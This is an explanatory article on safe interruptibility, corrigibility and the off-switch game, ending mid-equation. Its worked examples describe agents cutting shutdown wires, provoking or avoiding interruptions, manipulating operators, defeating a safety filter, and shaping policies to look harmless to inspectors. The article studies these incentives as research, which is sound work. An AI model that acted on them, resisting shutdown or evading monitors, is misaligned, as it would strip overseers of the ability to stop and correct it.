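# Safe interruptibility and the off-switch game: how later work narrowed the results of 2016 and 2017

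## Why a machine might resist being switched off

Safe interruptibility and the off-switch game are two mathematical treatments of how to build an artificial intelligence (AI) that lets people stop it even when it could prevent them. Alan Turing touched on the problem in a 1951 radio address, when he imagined people controlling a thinking machine by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Debate over whether that would work stayed mostly informal until the 2010s. In 2016, Orseau and Armstrong proved in *Safely Interruptible Agents* that some learning algorithms do not learn to avoid interruptions, meaning temporary overrides that make a machine do what its operators choose. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues at Berkeley proved in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) that a robot unsure of its goal can gain by leaving its off switch working. Both results use standard ideas about reward,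 learning and uncertainty, and both respond to an earlier attempt that fell short.

### An agent that maximises reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward, a number it receives after each action. The usual model is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state and picks an action. The current state and action determine the reward and the probabilities of the possible next states, regardless of what happened earlier. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

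Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for every step it spends sorting boxes. Its off switch works through a wire that the robot can cut.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wire intact | sort | 1 | wire intact (90%) or off (10%) |
| Wire intact | cut the wire | 0 | wire cut |
| Wire cut | sort | 1 | wire cut |
| Off | none | 0 | off |

Let γ be 0.9. Once the wire is cut, the robot sorts forever and its total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If it leaves the wire alone and always sorts, its total V satisfies V = 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × V, so V is about 5.3. If it uses one step to cut the wire, it gets 0 for that step and 10 from the next step on, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 now. The best policy is therefore to cut the wire. The designers never gave the robot a wish to survive, but they rewarded it for sorting boxes, which it can't do while inactive.

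The same reasoning applies to tasks other than sorting boxes. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that self-preservation is an instrumental goal, a step towards nearly any other goal an agent might have. Stuart Russell's version, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues quote, is that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. They contrast this with the view, also common at the time, that a machine has no reason to resist shutdown unless someone programs a survival instinct into it. The box-sorting robot is a counterexample to that view, but only under certain conditions. The robot has to be able to cut the wire and has to know or learn what cutting it does. The chance of shutdown has to be high enough to justify losing a step of work, which in this example means above 1 in 81 per step. Running also has to be worth more than being off, since a robot that expected only negative rewards would have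 reason to seek shutdown.

### Q-learning and Sarsa

The sums above assume that the robot knows the table. A learning agent usually does not know it, so it estimates Q-values instead. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected discounted total from taking action a in state s and following some policy afterwards. The same action in the same state can therefore have different Q-values under different policies. With the wire intact, sorting is worth about 5.3 if the robot goes on sorting at every later step, but about 8.3 if it sorts once and then cuts the wire at the next opportunity.

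Q-learning and Sarsa are two simple rules for learning Q-values from experience. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. Each rule moves the old estimate a fraction α, the learning rate, towards a new one:

| Rule | Update |
| --- | --- |
| Q-learning | Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ], with the maximum over all actions a′ |
| Sarsa | Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) ], with a′ the action the agent actually takes next |

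The Q-learning and Sarsa updates differ only in the term after γ. Q-learning uses the value of the best action available in the next state, whether or not the agent takes it. Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent does take there (the name stands for state, action, reward, state, action). Suppose the old estimate is 4, the reward is 1, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9, and the next state offers two actions, valued at 10 and 2. If the agent takes the action valued at 2, Q-learning still updates the estimate to 7, while Sarsa updates it to 3.4.

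Q-learning is called off-policy because it learns the value of a policy other than the one it follows, while Sarsa is called on-policy because it learns the value of the policy it follows. The two can learn different behaviour even without an off switch, because learning agents explore. A common scheme, ε-greedy, takes the action with the highest Q-value most of the time and a random action with small probability ε. In a standard teaching example, an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff and loses 1 point per step and 100 for a fall. Q-learning learns the shortest path, along the edge, and occasionally falls when exploration makes it step sideways. Sarsa takes its own random steps into account and learns a longer path further from the edge. If exploration fades slowly enough, both learn the best policy. An operator's repeated overrides differ from exploration because there is no reason for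 them to fade.

### Priors, posteriors and the value of information

So far, the agent has known its goal and been uncertain, at most, about how the world works. The off-switch game also models uncertainty about the goal, using ordinary probability.

A prior is the set of probabilities an agent assigns before it sees a piece of evidence. A courier might think a bridge is 60% likely to be open. Trying the bridge gains 10 if it is open and loses 20 if it is closed, and taking the long road is worth 0. With this prior, trying the bridge has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so the courier takes the long road.

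A posterior is the prior updated on the evidence. Suppose a car comes from the direction of the bridge, and that this is twice as likely when the bridge is open as when it is closed. The odds that the bridge is open double from 3:2 to 3:1, a probability of 75%. Trying the bridge now has an expected value of 2.5, so the courier should try it.

The expected value of information is how much better the agent expects to do if it can find something out before it chooses. Before the car appeared, a reliable traffic bulletin would have let the courier cross when the bridge was open and take the long road otherwise, for an expected value of 6. The best option without the bulletin was worth 0, so the bulletin was worth 6. It is worth 5 after the car appears, and would be worth nothing to a courier already certain about the bridge. Free information that the agent interprets correctly never has negative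 value, because the agent can always act as it would have without it.

### Corrigibility

In 2015 Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *Corrigibility*, gave the problem a name and a list of requirements. An agent is corrigible if it cooperates with attempts to correct it. They asked for at least four things:

1. The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
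2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the fault.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds other agents.

The list requires much more than an agent that happens not to resist being switched off. A machine that left the button alone would still fail to meet the requirements if it talked its operators out of pressing it or built a helper that has no button.

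Soares and colleagues rejected two obvious fixes. The first is to subtract points for deception or for blocking the button. They argued that this leaves the underlying incentive in place, so the agent would search for forms of influence that the penalty's definition misses. Programmers should not build a system that runs such a search, even if they expect the search to fail. The second fix is to make the agent uncertain about its utility function, which scores outcomes for it as reward does for a learner. Their example is an agent built to maximise people's internal satisfaction without knowing what produces it. The agent would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. It is uncertain about what satisfies people, but the mistake is in the instruction to maximise satisfaction. This objection is important to the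 later debate because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built their result on uncertainty about the utility function a year later.

Soares and colleagues simplified the problem so that they could analyse it. In their model, the agent acts once, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The programmers have a normal utility function U_N, which is their possibly flawed first attempt at stating the task, and a shutdown utility function U_S that rewards stopping. Soares and colleagues wanted to combine the two so that the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, has no incentive to prevent or cause a press, builds only successors that respond to the button in the same way, and otherwise pursues U_N.

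An agent rewarded for shutting down may still resist the switch if the reward is too small, or try to get itself switched off if the reward is too large. Suppose the box-sorting robot receives a one-off reward on entering the off state. If the reward is below about 7.9, cutting the wire is still the better plan. If it is above 10, the robot scores higher off than on, so it gains by getting someone to press the switch. Soares and colleagues proved general versions of both failures. They thought the second potentially very dangerous, since an agent that cannot reach its own button might deliberately cause harm to make people press it. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, by contrast propose giving an AI the goal of being shut down. Such a system would press its own button if it ever escaped control, so its shutdown would act as a tripwire for dangerous capabilities. They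 argue that the manipulation problem is not so serious.

### Utility indifference

A reward for being switched off can be set to match exactly what the agent gives up, so that it is neither too small nor too large. The idea comes from Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010). He imagined an AI whose motives nobody fully understands, and a guard who can destroy it by detonating explosives. The threat does little by itself, because a capable AI that means to defect will first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard. If the AI did not care whether the explosives went off, it would have no reason to do this, and the guard could still destroy it.

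Armstrong's construction picks a chance event X, such as a quantum measurement, and wires the explosives to it. For any history leading up to X, write U(E₁) for the AI's expected utility if X happens and U(E₀) for its expected utility if it does not. Then change the AI's utility function u in the worlds where X happens, and nowhere else, to

v = u − U(E₁) + U(E₀).

If survival is worth 40 to the AI and destruction 0, the correction adds 40 to destruction. Both outcomes are then worth 40, so an AI that maximises v makes the same decisions before X whatever the probability of X. This method, called utility indifference, compensates the agent for shutdown so that it expects the same utility either way. The correction works on whatever utility function the AI already has, so the designers need not understand what it values. They could instead alter the AI's beliefs so that it thought detonation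 impossible, but *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, a forum post on the same scheme, warns that a superintelligence might work out that humans had done this, and why. Armstrong had doubts about his own version too. People may be unable to sort possible worlds into the right groups, delegating the job to the AI is risky, and an AI that rewrites itself might undermine the arrangement.

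Soares and colleagues carried the idea over to the shutdown button. When nobody presses it, their agent receives U_N. When somebody does, it receives U_S plus a correction:

f(a₁) = E[U_N | not pressed; a₁] − E[U_S | pressed; a₁],

where a₁ is the agent's first action and E[…] an expected value. In a longer setting the correction has to follow every turn of events, because an agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery would otherwise acquire a reason to avoid shutdown.

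For the box-sorting robot, the correction amounts to a reward of 10. Sorting with the wire intact is then worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, while cutting the wire is still worth 9. The robot therefore leaves the wire alone, but only because cutting it would use up a step of sorting. If the robot could cut the wire without missing a box, both options would be worth 10, and it would have no reason to prefer keeping the switch. If maintaining the switch took any time away from sorting, the robot would let it break.

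Soares and colleagues proved this in general. Their agent always prefers an action that is better by U_N, however slightly, even if the action ruins its ability to shut down. For example, an agent that writes the software for a fleet of construction machines will make no effort to ensure that those machines obey the button. This happens because the agent must behave exactly like a U_N maximiser until someone presses the button, and a U_N maximiser would make no such effort. They also found that the agent behaves as though no one will ever press the button, and can therefore gain by arranging for a press whenever events turn out badly. A variant by Armstrong avoids the neglect of the switch, but they noted that it still leads agents to take bad gambles. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues summarised the 2015 result as showing that the robot is, at best, indifferent between disabling its off switch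 and switching itself off. This falls well short of the third and fourth requirements, which call for an agent that acts to keep the switch working.

### Two questions

In 2016, Orseau and Armstrong asked whether repeatedly interrupting an agent while it learns distorts what it learns. They assumed that the designers had written a correct reward function. They worried that an agent which expects reward from whatever people keep interrupting may learn to avoid the interruptions, for example by disabling the button. In their example, a robot can sort boxes indoors or, for more reward, fetch boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains someone has to shut the robot down and carry it in. Because of these interruptions alone, the robot may learn that going out earns little reward. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where three of *Corrigibility*'s four authors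 worked, described utility indifference as meant for interventions on an agent's goals, and interruptibility as meant for interventions on its everyday behaviour.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered a robot that knows a human may press its off switch and can disable the switch beforehand. They asked whether the robot would choose to leave the switch working. Any resistance would come from the robot's planning rather than from a skewed training history. Compensating a robot for being switched off had, at best, made it indifferent between keeping the switch and disabling it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for a strict preference for keeping it, based on the value of information, by treating the human's decision to press the switch as evidence about what the robot should do.

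## First view: keep interruptions out of what the agent learns

In Orseau and Armstrong's warehouse example, the robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors, 1 for carrying a box in from outside, and 0 for a trip cut short when people carry it back in from the rain. If a trip and a round of sorting each count as one job, the robot should go out, since a completed trip earns more. But if half of its trips are interrupted, a trip earns only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay inside. The operators still want boxes from outside, and their reward function reflects this. The robot stays in because it treats the people who carry it back as part of the task, like the distance to the door.

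If interruptions tended to leave the robot somewhere rewarding, it would instead learn to provoke them. Either bias is a serious problem when people will not always be there to interrupt the robot. Staff who train a Mars rover on Earth might switch it off and carry it back to its starting point whenever it leaves the test area. Nobody will do that on Mars, so a rover that had learned to rely on it would be badly prepared.

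Deleting the data from every interrupted run, an obvious remedy, can itself bias what the agent learns. The forum post *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives a small example. An agent chooses between actions a and b. One step later, action b brings an average reward of 1/2 and action a brings 1/3, so b is better. After action a, chance decides which of two states the agent enters. Suppose operators interrupt every run that enters the first state, and the designers delete those runs. The remaining data for action a come only from runs through the second state, so its average reward appears to be 2/3. The agent therefore switches to action a, does worse at its task and is interrupted more often than before.

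### Interruptions as forced actions

Orseau and Armstrong change how an interruption enters the agent's data, without altering the data itself. In the warehouse story, the interruption is an event in the environment, so the robot tries to fetch a box and ends up indoors without one. In their framework, an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's policy. The robot itself performs the action "stop and go in", as if it had chosen to, and later returns to its own policy. Its data then correctly show that going in empty-handed earns nothing, without suggesting that attempts to fetch a box fail half the time.

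An interruption scheme has three parts, which the designers specify:

- The initiation function I assigns each history of actions and observations a number from 0 to 1, for whether an interruption should start. It might be 1 when a sensor detects a cliff edge or when an operator sends a signal by remote control.
- The bound θ_t, also from 0 to 1, limits the probability that an interruption takes effect at time t.
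- The interruption policy π^INT chooses the agent's actions during an interruption. It might make the robot step back from the cliff or stop moving.

Let π be the agent's own policy, or base policy, and h the history so far. The agent then follows the interruptible policy

INT^θ(π)(a | h) = θ_t I(h) π^INT(a | h) + (1 − θ_t I(h)) π(a | h).

Suppose an operator is sending the signal (I = 1) and θ is 0.9. If the interruption policy always brakes and the base policy brakes 20% of the time, the robot brakes with probability 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92.

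θ is the probability that the agent obeys once someone has pressed the button, not the probability that someone presses it, so it is part of the agent's design. If θ is 0.9, the robot ignores one press in ten. The draws are independent at each step, so if an operator holds the button down for three steps, the robot will ignore all three only once in 1,000 attempts.

The switch is designed to fail sometimes so that the agent can find out what would have happened if it had carried on. If operators always turn a robot back at the same door, it can never learn what is on the other side. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let θ start below 1 but require it to approach 1 over time.

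### The definition

A safely interruptible agent may have a long history of interruptions, but it comes to act as well as it could if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again. To make this exact, let h_t be the history that the interruptible policy has produced by time t. Let V^π(h_t) be the expected discounted reward from following the base policy π from then on with no interruptions. Let V^opt(h_t) be the highest value that any policy could achieve from the same point, again with no interruptions. The base policy is safely interruptible in the strong sense if, with probability 1,

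V^opt(h_t) − V^π(h_t) → 0 as t → ∞.

It is safely interruptible in the weak sense if the average gap vanishes:

(1/t) Σ_{k=1}^{t} [ V^opt(h_k) − V^π(h_k) ] → 0 as t → ∞.

The weak version lets the agent keep making serious mistakes forever, provided they take up a shrinking share of its time. Both versions must hold in every environment in the class, and for every initiation function and interruption policy. The designers may choose the sequence of θ to suit the scheme, as long as it tends to 1.

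Both values start from the situation the learner has actually reached. Orseau and Armstrong took this way of comparing policies from Lattimore and Hutter's *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011). It gives optimality a meaning in environments where a learner can make irreversible mistakes. But, as Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge, it also counts an agent as optimal after it has trapped itself in an inescapable "hell", because no policy could do better from there. A robot that has driven itself off a quay would satisfy the definition of safe interruptibility for the same reason.

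Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, group safe interruptibility with utility indifference, the compensation scheme described earlier. One aim of such methods is what Armstrong and O'Rourke call effective disbelief, where an agent acts as if an event will not happen without having to believe that it won't. They compare two agents betting on a coin. The first is certain of tails and will bet on tails at any odds. The second is unsure of the result but receives a fixed reward whenever the coin lands heads. It will also bet on tails at any odds, because the bet can only affect its reward if the coin lands tails. A safely interruptible agent resembles the second agent in that it may have plenty of evidence that people will stop it, but this evidence does not influence what it does.

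### Why maximising actual reward fails

An agent that already has the best policy for the uninterrupted task is safely interruptible (Theorem 7), which follows directly from the definition because interruptions do not alter its policy. Designers could therefore train an agent to the optimum first and add the switch afterwards. But a useful agent may have to keep learning in a changing environment while people interrupt it, so Orseau and Armstrong wanted more.

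An alternative is the policy that collects the most reward given the interruptions that actually occur. Orseau and Armstrong call this the int-optimal policy and prove that it can lack even the weak form of the property (Theorem 8). Their counterexample has two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In s₁, action a gives a reward of 1 and leads to s₂, while action b gives 0.9 and leaves the agent in s₁. In s₂, action a again gives 1. Interruptions occur only in s₂, with probability θ, and force the agent to take action b, which gives 0 there.

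Without interruptions, the best policy always takes a, for a total of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. An agent that always takes b in s₁ gets 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and is never interrupted, because it never enters s₂. If θ is at least 0.5, an agent that always takes a gets 1 from the first step, at most 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in expectation from the second, and at most 0.5 from all later steps combined. Its total is at most 1.75, which is less than the 1.8 from always taking b. The int-optimal agent therefore stays in s₁ forever, and its value remains 0.2 below the uninterrupted optimum at every step.

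The figure of 1.75 allows for only the first possible interruption. For an exact value, suppose that a keeps the agent in s₂ and the forced b returns it to s₁. With θ at 0.5, the values V₁ and V₂ of the two states under the policy "always choose a" satisfy

V₁ = 1 + 0.5 V₂ and V₂ = 0.5 (1 + 0.5 V₂) + 0.5 (0.5 V₁),

which gives V₁ = 1.6 and V₂ = 1.2. Avoidance becomes the better policy as soon as θ exceeds 2/9, or about 22%. (If a returns the agent to s₁ and b keeps it in s₂, V₁ is still 1.6 and the threshold is 3/11.) Since θ has to approach 1, it passes the threshold sooner or later.

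The agent makes no mistake by staying in s₁. With these interruptions, staying is worth 1.8 and the alternative 1.6, so more data or better planning would only confirm its choice. Designers who want safe interruptibility therefore have to accept an agent that collects less reward than it could.

### Q-learning, Sarsa and Safe Sarsa

Q-learning is safely interruptible in the strong sense (Theorem 14). Its update uses the value of the best action in the next state, so the update is the same whether the agent or its operators choose the action that follows. Interruptions affect which actions the agent tries and how often. But if it still tries every action in every state infinitely often, its estimates converge to the correct values for the uninterrupted task. The agent then acts optimally whenever nobody is interrupting it.

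Sarsa lacks even the weak form of safe interruptibility (Theorem 15). Its update uses the action the agent takes next, even when the interruption policy forced that action. Sarsa therefore learns the value of the interruptible policy and ends up behaving like the int-optimal agent.

Orseau and Armstrong fix this with one change to the update, and call the result Safe Sarsa. To update its estimate for an action, the agent draws the next action a′ from its own policy, whether or not it then takes a′. A forced action therefore has no effect on the estimate for the previous action. Safe Sarsa converges to the same values with or without interruptions, and it is safely interruptible in the strong sense (Theorem 17).

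In the two-state example, with the forced b returning the agent to s₁, the estimates approach these values as θ approaches 1:

| Algorithm | Next action used in the update | Value of a in s₁ | Value of b in s₁ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning | the best by current estimates | 2 | 1.9 |
| Sarsa | the one taken, forced or not | 1.45 | 1.8 |
| Safe Sarsa | one drawn from the agent's own policy | 2 | 1.9 |

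All three algorithms learn that b is a poor action in s₂. Only Sarsa lowers its estimate of a in s₁ as a result, so it alone learns to avoid the place where interruptions happen.

These results depend on the interruption changing the agent's action. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which later tested learning algorithms on the problem, contrasts this with forcing the agent to stay in the same state. The agent's data then show that it tried to move forward and stayed where it was, which Q-learning cannot distinguish from hitting a wall. Carrying the warehouse robot indoors, taken literally, is also an intervention in the environment, so the designers would have to make the robot register being carried as its own action.

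### The conditions

The proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa assume a finite Markov decision process with bounded rewards, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The box-sorting robot fails the last condition because it cannot leave its off state and cannot mend the wire. The learning rates must also shrink so that their sum is infinite, which lets the agent overcome any initial error, and the sum of their squares is finite, which lets noise average out. The framework has a single learner, a restriction that *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) later removed.

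The most demanding condition is endless exploration. The agent's own policy has to become greedy, choosing what it estimates to be the best action, yet the agent must still try every action in every state infinitely often despite the interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong give a schedule that achieves this. On the n-th visit to a state, the agent explores with probability c/√n, and θ is 1 − c′/√n, where c and c′ are constants above 0 and no greater than 1. If there are m possible actions, the agent then takes any particular one on that visit with probability at least

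(1/m) × (c/√n) × (c′/√n) = cc′/(mn).

The sum of 1/n over all n is infinite, which guarantees that the agent tries the action infinitely often. If the probability of ignoring a press shrank like 1/n instead, the product would shrink like 1/n^1.5, which has a finite sum. The guarantee would fail, and the agent might stop trying an action while its estimate was still wrong.

With c′ at 1, the agent obeys 90% of presses on its 100th visit to a state and 99% on its 10,000th. A smaller c′ makes the switch reliable sooner, but the agent then learns more slowly what it would gain by continuing. A second schedule, which sets θ to 1 − c′/log t, depends on elapsed time and is far slower. With c′ at 1, the agent needs more than 10^43 steps to reach 99%. Under either schedule, the switch never becomes fully reliable in a state where operators always press the button and the agent keeps returning, so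 it makes a poor emergency stop. Designers can set θ to 1 wherever a failure would be dangerous, but they lose the guarantee that the agent learns the right policy. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether θ could rise faster without this loss.

### An ideal agent

Few realistic tasks have a small, finite set of states that the agent can revisit forever. Orseau and Armstrong therefore asked whether a much more general learner could be safely interruptible. The best-known candidate, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI, plans using a prior over all computable environments. It was unsuitable because it can stop exploring too early and never learn to act optimally.

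They used an agent devised by Lattimore and Hutter instead. It works through a fixed list of all deterministic computable environments, finds the first one consistent with everything it has observed, and follows the best policy for that environment. It occasionally acts at random, for stretches that grow longer over time.

With two changes, this agent is safely interruptible in the weak sense when θ_t is 1 − 1/log(t + 1) (Theorem 18). The first change makes it start exploring more often, with a probability that falls like 1/√t instead of 1/t. At the original rate, θ_t could only have risen like 1 − 1/log(log t), which is about 0.62 after a million steps, compared with 0.93 at the new rate. The second change stops the agent from switching environments between bouts of exploration, which simplifies the proof.

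The proof is by contradiction. The agent discards any environment that its observations rule out and never discards the true one, so it eventually settles on one environment in the list. Suppose this environment kept leading the agent to act much worse than it could. Then some short sequence of actions would reveal that the environment was wrong. Uninterrupted stretches of random exploration that contain this sequence occur infinitely often, so the agent would already have discarded that environment.

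Lattimore and Hutter had shown that no policy can achieve the strong form of optimality in all deterministic computable environments, at least with a computable discount function. No computable policy can achieve even the weak form, so nobody could build the agent in Theorem 18. Orseau and Armstrong offer it as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward.

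The result refutes the claim that capability alone makes an agent resist interruption. But the agent plans as if it will never be interrupted, because θ and I are part of the agent and its list of possible environments describes only the world outside it. An agent that also modelled its own switch, and planned for the reward it would actually get, would have the incentives of the int-optimal agent in Theorem 8.

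In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky (2017) made the related objection that the method only changes what happens after an interruption, so it does not help with an AI that foresees its first one. He added that a sufficiently advanced AI that knew about its interruptibility code would have no reason to keep it. The first point applies better to Q-learning than to the agent in Theorem 18, which looks ahead but leaves interruptions out of its plans. The second point seems right. The framework does not include actions that let an agent rewrite its own learning rule, so the theorems do not cover agents that can.

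### What a safely interruptible agent will not do

Safe interruptibility gives an agent no reason to keep its off switch working. The agent learns the best policy for a world without interruptions, where the switch has no use. It will not make a detour to disable the switch, since the detour would only reduce its reward. But if its best route runs over the switch's cable, it will cut the cable and will not report the damage. Soares and colleagues found that agents built on utility indifference also have no reason to keep the switch working.

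People now often use "interruptibility" more broadly. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, it means that operators can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent cannot tamper with the mechanisms for doing so. The document advises developers to build those mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop. Orseau and Armstrong's theorems remove one motive for tampering that the agent would otherwise acquire through training, but they do not provide a barrier against tampering. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026), on drones, still uses the narrower sense. It treats safe interruptibility as a question about learning, separate from shields that block or replace unsafe actions.

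Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the reward function is correct. Suppose that the designers forgot to penalise blocking a fire exit, and that the quickest way to store boxes is to stack them there. Operators can pull the robot away, but it will go back each time, because it has learned nothing from their interventions. The designers want this behaviour when people stop the robot because of rain, but when people stop it because its goal is wrong, someone still has to correct the reward function. The uses that Orseau and Armstrong suggest are therefore temporary, such as moving a robot out of a delicate situation or borrowing it for a task that its reward function does not cover.

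A safely interruptible agent does not prepare for a stop either. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a robot that operators interrupt for an hour at 2 a.m. every night. Ideally, the robot would accept the interruption and organise its work so that the pause did little damage. But an agent that acts as if no interruption will come may start a delicate job at 1:55. Safe interruptibility rules out planning around the pause, and Orseau and Armstrong thought that scheduled interruptions might need a completely different solution.

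"Safely Interruptible Agents" also leaves open whether every learning algorithm can easily be made safely interruptible. It gives policy search, a family of methods that adjust the policy directly to increase reward, as a doubtful case. Safe Sarsa works by changing which next action enters a Q-value update, so the same change can't be made to a method that keeps no Q-values.

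## Which learning algorithms ignore interruptions

Q-learning, which is off-policy, is safely interruptible, and ordinary Sarsa, which is on-policy, is not. This suggests that off-policy algorithms ignore interruptions and on-policy algorithms learn to avoid them. *AI Safety Gridworlds*, written by a DeepMind team that included Orseau, adopted this rule and added that a simple change can sometimes repair an on-policy algorithm. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, argued that the rule is wrong because an algorithm's response depends on the objective it optimises, and two on-policy algorithms can have different objectives.

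### The off-switch grid

A gridworld is a small board on which an agent moves one cell at a time. In the off-switch grid, the agent is a warehouse robot that has to walk through a narrow corridor to a goal. It loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode. People often have to stop the robot in the corridor so that it doesn't collide with other workers. One tile represents these interruptions. When the robot enters it, there is a 50% chance that it must stay there until the episode ends at step 100, still losing a point per step. A button elsewhere on the board disables the interruptions, but using it makes the route longer.

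Suppose the direct route takes 10 steps and the detour over the button takes 14. The direct route scores 40 if nobody stops the robot and −100 if somebody does, so it averages −30. The detour always scores 36, so an agent that maximises reward will press the button. The designers want it to take the direct route anyway, so they also score it on a hidden performance measure that counts reward only in episodes without an interruption. By this measure the direct route scores 40 and the detour 36. The measure is a rough substitute for Orseau and Armstrong's definition, and can fail if the agent knows in advance whether an interruption is coming.

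The DeepMind team trained two agents built on neural networks. A2C is an on-policy algorithm that adjusts its policy directly, guided by an estimate of how well that policy is doing. Rainbow is an elaborate, off-policy descendant of Q-learning. The team trained each agent for a million steps from 20 random starting points and dropped the worst quarter of the runs because A2C tended to be unstable. A2C learned to press the button and Rainbow did not, which made a difference of only 4 points in the plots.

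A2C and Rainbow differ in many other ways, so this result can't show that on-policy learning was the cause. A second grid allowed a more controlled comparison. The agent earns 50 for reaching the gold and can pick up 5 more by drinking whisky on the way. The whisky raises its exploration rate to 0.9, so most of its later moves are random and it takes much longer to reach the gold. The team ran Rainbow twice on this grid, once with its usual Q-learning update and once with a Sarsa update. The Q-learning version drank the whisky and scored lower, because its update estimated the value of being drunk as if the agent could still walk straight to the gold. The Sarsa version learned to go round the whisky.

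Even this comparison depended on how many steps of reward Rainbow used in each update. As first published, Rainbow adds up the rewards from several steps before adding its estimate of the value of the best next action. *AI Safety Gridworlds* used a single step instead, because with three steps the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky. A three-step update includes the rewards that follow two later actions, regardless of who or what chose them. A standard Rainbow agent might therefore respond to interruptions too, although the paper reports the effect only for the whisky.

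### Freezing the agent or overriding its action

When the robot in the corridor is stopped, the learner can record either the action the robot proposed or the one it carried out. Suppose the robot proposes "left" and the stopping mechanism replaces this with "up", which leaves the robot where it is. If the learner records "up", it correctly learns that going up from this tile leads nowhere. If it records "left", it learns that pressing the button lets the robot go left, so even a Q-learning robot will press it.

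Rainbow originally recorded the action it had proposed. The DeepMind team had to change the code to record the action that took place instead, and *AI Safety Gridworlds* notes that the result depends on this change. So being off-policy does not by itself make an algorithm safe to interrupt.

Möhn's *(Non-)Interruptibility of Sarsa(λ) and Q-Learning* tested both algorithms on the cart-pole task, where a learner balances a pole on a moving cart. An interruption ended the episode whenever the cart went more than 1 unit to the right. Möhn first reported that, with these interruptions, both algorithms kept further to the left, but later marked the notebook as outdated because the conclusions did not seem to hold up. A second version with ten times as much data left Möhn with "more questions than answers". Even a clear effect on Q-learning would not have contradicted the theorem, because ending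 an episode changes the environment and does not override an action.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* also mentions a proposal by Riedl and Harrison that removes the interruption from the agent's experience. When someone stops the robot, the episode continues in simulation, and the agent learns from the simulated steps.

### A decision process with modified actions

Langlois and Everitt wanted a model that covered more than off switches. A robot may have limits on what it is allowed to do, or a worn motor that no longer carries out its commands. Engineers may compress its policy to fit cheaper hardware and introduce errors. In all these cases the action that occurs can differ from the one the policy chose. Their modified-action Markov decision process, or MAMDP, adds one component to the ordinary model:

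P_A(a | π, s) = the probability that action a occurs in state s when the agent's policy is π.

In an ordinary Markov decision process, this is π(a | s). Orseau and Armstrong's interruptible policy is another special case if interruptions depend only on the current state and θ is fixed.

The MAMDP is more general because P_A takes the whole policy as input. A supervisor can therefore react in one state to what the agent would do in another, or examine the activations of a neural network and let the agent proceed only if they look acceptable. Langlois and Everitt call the agent's own policy the virtual policy and call the resulting pattern of actions the empirical policy.

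An agent that loses reward to such modifications could avoid them in two ways. It could change its environment, for example by hiding from its supervisor or disabling the off switch beforehand. Langlois and Everitt call a preference for doing so an adversarial state incentive. It could also shape its policy so that the modification does not trigger, for example by making a neural network look harmless to someone inspecting it. They call a preference for this an adversarial policy incentive. In an earlier experiment, William Saunders and colleagues trained an agent behind a learned filter for dangerous actions, and the agent learned to produce inputs that defeated the filter.

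Langlois and Everitt identify an algorithm's incentives by drawing a causal diagram of the problem it effectively solves. The algorithm has an incentive to respond to P_A only if P_A influences some reward along two routes, one through the choice of policy and one that bypasses it. The algorithm can gain by shaping its policy if the routes meet before the policy route has passed through a state of the environment, and by steering the environment if they meet at a state or later.

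### Three objectives that come apart

Reinforcement learning has several standard definitions of the best policy, which are equivalent in an ordinary Markov decision process. Langlois and Everitt showed that these definitions can lead to different policies when something modifies the agent's actions.

The most direct objective, reward maximisation, is to choose the policy with the highest expected total of discounted rewards. Evolution strategies do this by trying many variants of a policy and moving towards those that scored well, without using the structure of states and actions. Policies satisfy this objective exactly when they are optimal for the MAMDP (Proposition 1). This follows from the definition, because the total already reflects the effect of P_A. Reward maximisation therefore allows both incentives. Few reinforcement learning algorithms use it directly, because ignoring the structure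 of the task usually makes learning much harder.

Q-learning instead looks for values that satisfy the Bellman optimality equation,

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[ max Q(s′, a′) ],

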